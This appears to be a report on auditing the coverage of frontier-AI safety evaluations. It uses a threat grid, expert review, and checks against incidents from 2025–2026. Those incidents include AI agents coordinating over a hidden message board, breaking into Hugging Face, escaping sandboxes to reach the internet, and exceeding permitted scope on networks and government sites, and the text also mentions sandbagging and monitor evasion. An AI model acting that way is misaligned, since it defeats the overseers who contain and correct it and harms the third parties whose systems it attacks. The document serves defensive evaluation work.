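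According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their channel for coordinating, and they later used it while breaking into the two companies' systems. Tests run before and after the patch would have the same code on the grid, but the later test might have looked reassuring if it had ended before the agents recreated the channel.

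Listing every sequence of configurations is impractical. The example grid has 615 consistent configurations, which make about 233 million (615³) sequences of three. Experts can immediately discard nearly all of these because they know which steps lead to which.

AI can also change which stage of an attack costs the most. Suppose the three stages cost $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, and AI cuts the first by 90%. The total falls from $100,000 to $37,000, and the second stage's share rises from a fifth to more than half. The most important test may then be one that nobody has built. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to such changes, and plan to keep updating their list of attacks and bottlenecks.

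### Combining experts and a grid

Enumeration and expert selection fail in different cases, which is a good reason to use both. The order matters, because people who have seen a list find it hard to think of threats that aren't on it.

A small group of experts first writes down the threats that worry them most, working from causes and bottlenecks, before seeing the grid. The auditor then codes each threat using the grid's parameters. If a threat does not fit, the grid lacks a value or a parameter. For example, an expert might describe an attack through a vetted customer's account when the access parameter has no such option. Next, the auditor takes the untested groups of configurations back to the experts and asks for a plausible attack in each. In the example grid, 25 of the 30 groups have no test, so this would take about 25 hours at an hour per group. The auditor lists threats that involve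 a sequence of steps separately, with the coded steps in order.

The auditor can prepare the grid first and then ask experts to rank what is in it. This takes less of the experts' time and suits a developer that repeats the audit for each new model and has already debated the parameters. It is riskier in a first audit, because the experts may spend all their time on the auditor's categories and never mention a threat outside them.

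A developer can have two teams select threats independently, one from expertise and the other from the grid, and compare their lists once both have finished. A threat that only the experts found may mean the grid is missing a parameter. A threat that only the grid team found may be an oversight by the experts, or they may have a good reason for leaving it out, which they can now write down. Using two teams takes roughly twice as much work. The teams are also less independent than they look if they work for the same company and have read the same papers, so agreement between them is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

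For most developers, the best choice is to have experts list threats first and then use the grid to check for any they left out. This order still lets experts spend their most productive hours on the worst outcomes, as the eSTRIDE team seemed to do. Two teams make more sense when a mistake would have severe consequences, or when models have gained an ability that makes the old threat list doubtful, as Astra's hacking skills did in 2026. In either design, as with the consistency check, someone from outside the evaluation team should help judge the gaps.

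## Testing whether the audit finds real gaps

An audit can produce a long list of gaps without finding any that matter. Developers could check the list by comparing it with real incidents, having a second team repeat the work, hiding a known evaluation from the auditor, and running tests in some of the lowest-ranked gaps. These checks, like the audit, are proposals.

### Looking back at incidents

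The auditor picks a cut-off date and builds the grid from what people knew by then, including the developer's published tests. The auditor then codes each later incident as if it were a test and looks up how that configuration was marked in the grid.

If an incident matches a configuration that the auditor had marked as a gap, the audit worked, provided the gap also ranked high enough for somebody to act on it. If the auditor had marked the configuration as covered, the test was weak or the auditor generalized a result too far. If the configuration had been excluded, the consistency check was wrong to rule it out. If the incident doesn't fit any configuration, the grid lacks a value or a parameter.

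Here are five incidents from 2025 and 2026, coded on the example grid:

| Incident | Code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion using Claude, reported August 2025 | Lone skilled criminal (no such value); cyber offence; public interface; firms; one agent | Nowhere, though the nearest configuration is a gap |
| State-linked espionage using Claude, reported November 2025 | State programme; cyber offence; public interface; firms; team of agents | Gap |
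| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | The model itself; cyber offence; developer-internal; firms; team of agents | Gap |
| Attack on a real website during an outside test, disclosed August 2026 | The model itself; cyber offence; outside tester (no such value); firms; one agent | Nowhere |
| Internet access from an OpenAI training run, September 2026 | The model itself; autonomous operation; developer-internal; disputed target; one agent | Covered, gap or excluded |

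In the extortion case, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal seems to have been a skilled person working alone, so the case falls between the grid's lone novice and its criminal group.

In the espionage case, Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used teams of Claude Code agents to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. An auditor would have excluded this threat from the audit if they had ruled out teams of agents on the public interface because the product seemed to run one agent at a time.

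Anthropic had published its models' scores on automated hacking challenges before both incidents. Such challenges usually don't specify the attacker, so an audit of public documents would have reported a gap for the espionage case and for the configuration nearest to the extortion case.

Before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had also tested whether they could exploit software flaws. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around such a test only after the incident. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A test of the public product would therefore have greatly understated the tendency of the same model inside the company, which is a good reason to keep access as a separate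 parameter.

OpenAI's published rules did not fill this gap. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level, and no model had officially reached it by July.

The attack on a website happened while Irregular, a security company, was testing OpenAI models in what it believed was an isolated environment. OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August that the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and that a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet. A model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI stressed that the test used reduced safeguards, unlike ordinary deployment. The example grid has no access value for an outside tester, so it could not have flagged this threat under any ranking.

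### One incident with three outcomes

The September incident is harder to classify. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training, but found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service.

If the target was OpenAI's own network controls, the incident has the same code as a test in GPT-6 Astra's system card, published 17 days earlier. The incident would therefore have counted as covered in the grid, even though in that test testers told the model to escape a sandbox, and nobody had told this agent to leave its restricted environment. If the target was the chatbot service, the incident matches none of the five tests coded from that card and falls in a gap.

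OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. An auditor who accepted this assumption might have used it to exclude every outside target for a model running inside the developer. That would have removed 33 configurations from the example grid, including the one in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face two months before.

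The date of the incident can also change the outcome. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, dates the incident to 2 September, the day before OpenAI published the Astra card, so the sandbox test would not yet have counted. IANS gives 20 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) says the resulting pause in training and evaluation began on 20 September, so the 2 September date looks like an error.

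### Hindsight and chance

These five codes do not show that the method works, because the example grid was written after all five incidents. Anyone who had read about the Hugging Face incident would think to include teams of agents and the developer's own systems.

An auditor who added other parameters suggested by the incident to a grid dated June 2026 would be cheating. For example, about 22% of the tasks in the evaluation that led to the intrusion had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Whether a task can be solved might therefore be a useful parameter for the next audit.

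OpenAI's review of its monitors has a similar weakness. The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation it had improved its monitor's ability to catch the behaviours involved, so the finding is weaker evidence of how the monitors would have performed in July.

An auditor can reduce hindsight by taking values only from lists published before the cut-off, such as RAND's 2024 scale of attackers. The auditor can also have a language model propose the values, if its training data ends before the incidents. The best protection is to seal a grid today and compare it with the following year's incidents, but the developer then has to wait for the result.

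The auditor also has to decide whose knowledge to count. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. An audit in June could have used the observation only if the auditor had access to internal records.

Outside evaluators have begun to get such access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one person from METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, but they could not query the model involved.

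A high score may also mean little, because the six example tests leave 609 of 615 configurations untested and nearly any incident would land in a gap. Scoring the ranking is fairer. Suppose the auditor had shortlisted six of the 30 groups of configurations. If incidents fell on groups at random, at least three of the five incidents would fall in shortlisted groups only about 6% of the time.

But incidents aren't random. Four of the five involve cyber offence, so a shortlist containing only "hacking" would have done well. A better comparison is with a list of the same length that experts wrote before the same date. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes observers who called the Hugging Face intrusion the first real instance of something researchers had long worried about. That incident counts in the grid's favour only if the grid would have moved the threat higher up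 the list.

More incidents would make this test stronger. KSL reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general has sued the company over at least 80 escapes from testing environments. Many of these incidents probably share a configuration, so the auditor should count configurations as well as incidents.

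Some incidents also come to light late. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. A look-back in August would have missed these incidents. None of the five incidents concerns biological or chemical weapons, so they cannot be used to test whether the audit ranks those threats sensibly.

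### Repeating the audit with a second team

If two competent teams produce very different lists of gaps, a developer cannot rely on either. The teams should work separately, and somebody should then compare their parameters, exclusions and coding of the tests.

Parameters are the hardest to compare, because teams may use different words for the same thing or divide one idea in different places. To address this, each team can place the same 30 short threat descriptions on its own grid. A threat that fits only one grid suggests that the other is missing a value. If one grid separates two threats that the other puts in the same configuration, the teams can discuss whether those threats need different tests.

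To compare exclusions, both teams have to judge the same pairs, so they should first agree on a common grid. Percent agreement is misleading here because nearly every pair is possible. Suppose one team excludes three of the 144 pairs, the other excludes five, and two of the exclusions are the same. The teams agree on 140 pairs, or 97%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.49, and only two of the six pairs excluded by either team were excluded by both. The auditor should report these six individually, with the number of configurations each would remove.

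Coding disagreements accumulate across parameters. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each parameter, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five values for only 59% of tests (0.9⁵). Measuring agreement on each parameter separately shows which definitions need work. For instance, coders would probably disagree about the target of the September incident, and perhaps about the capability, but not about the actor.

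Even teams that agree closely may both have left out the outside tester.

### Removing a known evaluation

In a removal test, someone takes one evaluation out of the suite and gives the rest to an auditor who does not know which is missing. The auditor places the remaining evaluations on the grid and ranks the gaps as usual. If the missing evaluation was important, its configuration should appear near the top of the ranking.

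The example suite shows that this can fail. The table gives the effect of removing each test from a suite that covers 50 of 141 consistent pairs, or 35%:

| Test removed | Pairs lost | Coverage left | Does a group lose its only test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices, weapons stand-in, released chatbot | 3 | 33% | No |
| 2. Criminal group, attack on a company network | 8 | 30% | Yes |
| 3. Novices, weapons stand-in, helpful-only model | 3 | 33% | No |
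| 4. The model's own behaviour in the developer's systems | 10 | 28% | Yes |
| 5. Criminal group, persuasion of individuals | 8 | 30% | Yes |
| 6. State programme, attack on a power plant | 8 | 30% | Yes |

Removing test 1 has almost no effect, even though it is the only test that measures how far a novice could get towards a weapon with the product on sale. Test 3 differs from it only in access, so the two tests share most of their pairs and belong to the same group. An auditor who ranks only the groups that have no test would not notice that test 1 was missing.

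This matters if novices succeed in test 3, because the developer then needs test 1 to find out whether its safeguards would have stopped them. The auditor could avoid the problem by treating a group as tested only when the results settle its most important configurations.

Passing a removal test is easier than finding an unknown gap. The auditor may know that developers usually run novice trials, and whoever chose the grid's values probably had existing tests in mind. A harder version would remove an evaluation whose absence few people had noticed, such as the one OpenAI created only after the Hugging Face intrusion.

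### Testing gaps that ranked low

Developers tend to test only the gaps at the top of the list, so they don't learn whether the ranking was wrong about the rest. Testing a random sample of low-ranked gaps can reveal such errors. Before any testing starts, the auditor should draw this sample and define what counts as a dangerous result, such as a success rate above a set level. Testers should not know how a gap ranked, because they may try less hard on one they expect to be harmless.

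If tests of ten low-ranked gaps find nothing dangerous, as many as 26% of all low-ranked gaps could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty tests lower that limit to about 10%, and 60 to about 5%. Developers are unlikely to run 60 human trials on threats they consider unimportant, so most of the tests would have to be automated, with a few expensive tests where automated tasks are uninformative.

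If low-ranked gaps turn out to be dangerous about as often as high-ranked ones, the ranking is useless, even if the grid is sound. The developer could then keep the list of gaps and replace the formula or the experts used to rank them.

These tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure. In an evaluation the UK's AI Security Institute began on 25 July 2026, agents from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access but had not told the agents how they could use it. The institute detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. A developer should therefore secure a low-ranked test as carefully as any other, because the test is meant to check whether the low rank is correct.

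### Results that would count against the method

An auditor can explain away almost any disappointing result afterwards, so the developer should write down what would count as failure before the checks begin. The right numbers depend on the developer, but it might give up the grid, or rebuild it, if any of these happened:

- Of the 20 highest-ranked gaps, tests find a capability that changes a decision in fewer than two.
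- More than a third of the next year's incidents fit no configuration.
- Experts working without a grid find the same confirmed gaps in fewer hours.

The first result should be interpreted carefully, because weak elicitation or sandbagging can make a dangerous gap look empty. One serious discovery might also justify testing 19 empty gaps. The developer should compare the grid's yield with that of the same number of tests chosen by experts, because some of those will also find nothing.

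Incidents outside the grid count more against the audit, because even a better ranking would miss them. A single one is a reason to add a parameter value, as with the outside tester. If they keep happening after each addition, threats are probably changing faster than anyone can list their parameters.

The most practical of the three comparisons is with what experts could find in the same time without the grid. Judging the example grid's pairs and asking experts about its untested groups takes about 37 hours in all. A second group of experts could spend the same time listing threats however they liked. If later tests confirmed as many of this group's gaps as the grid's, the developer should use the second group's approach instead of the grid.

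### When to run the audit again

An audit can go out of date before the developer has finished acting on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after new releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of a model's public interface. For a grid, most changes require only part of the work again:

| Trigger | What to redo |
|---|---|
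| A new access route, such as a scheme for vetted customers | Judge the 15 pairs that contain the new value, and look for tests among its 192 configurations |
| A new kind of context, such as agents that keep working for weeks | Judge 16 new pairs, and look for tests among 256 configurations |
| A new tool | Withdraw any inference from a failure that happened without the tool |
| A jump in capability | Reopen exclusions that depend on what models or attackers cannot do, and repeat the tests that older models failed |
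| A serious incident or near miss | Code it and correct whichever step went wrong |
| Six months without any of these | Check the dates and premises of all exclusions |

At five minutes a pair, the judgements for a new access route take 75 minutes, so a developer has little excuse for putting them off.

A jump in capability is harder to recognise than a new product. The developer could define it in advance as a score above anything in the current suite, or as success on a task that no earlier model had completed. Both new releases and additional training of existing models should count. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its reports under EU rules if additional training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether its most capable models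 need updated reports.

Reviews tied to public release come too late for some threats. The Hugging Face intrusion began during internal evaluations, and the September incident happened during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That is a natural point to check the part of the grid where the model itself is the actor.

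Later stages offer more points at which to test the audit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can use it with the internet and company systems, which research models do not have during training. Each move therefore changes the access or context value, and test results from the previous stage may no longer apply.

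After an incident, the developer may have to stop work while it checks. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. An auditor could likewise suspend every mark that depends on the failed safeguard, then restore each one only when somebody has checked it.
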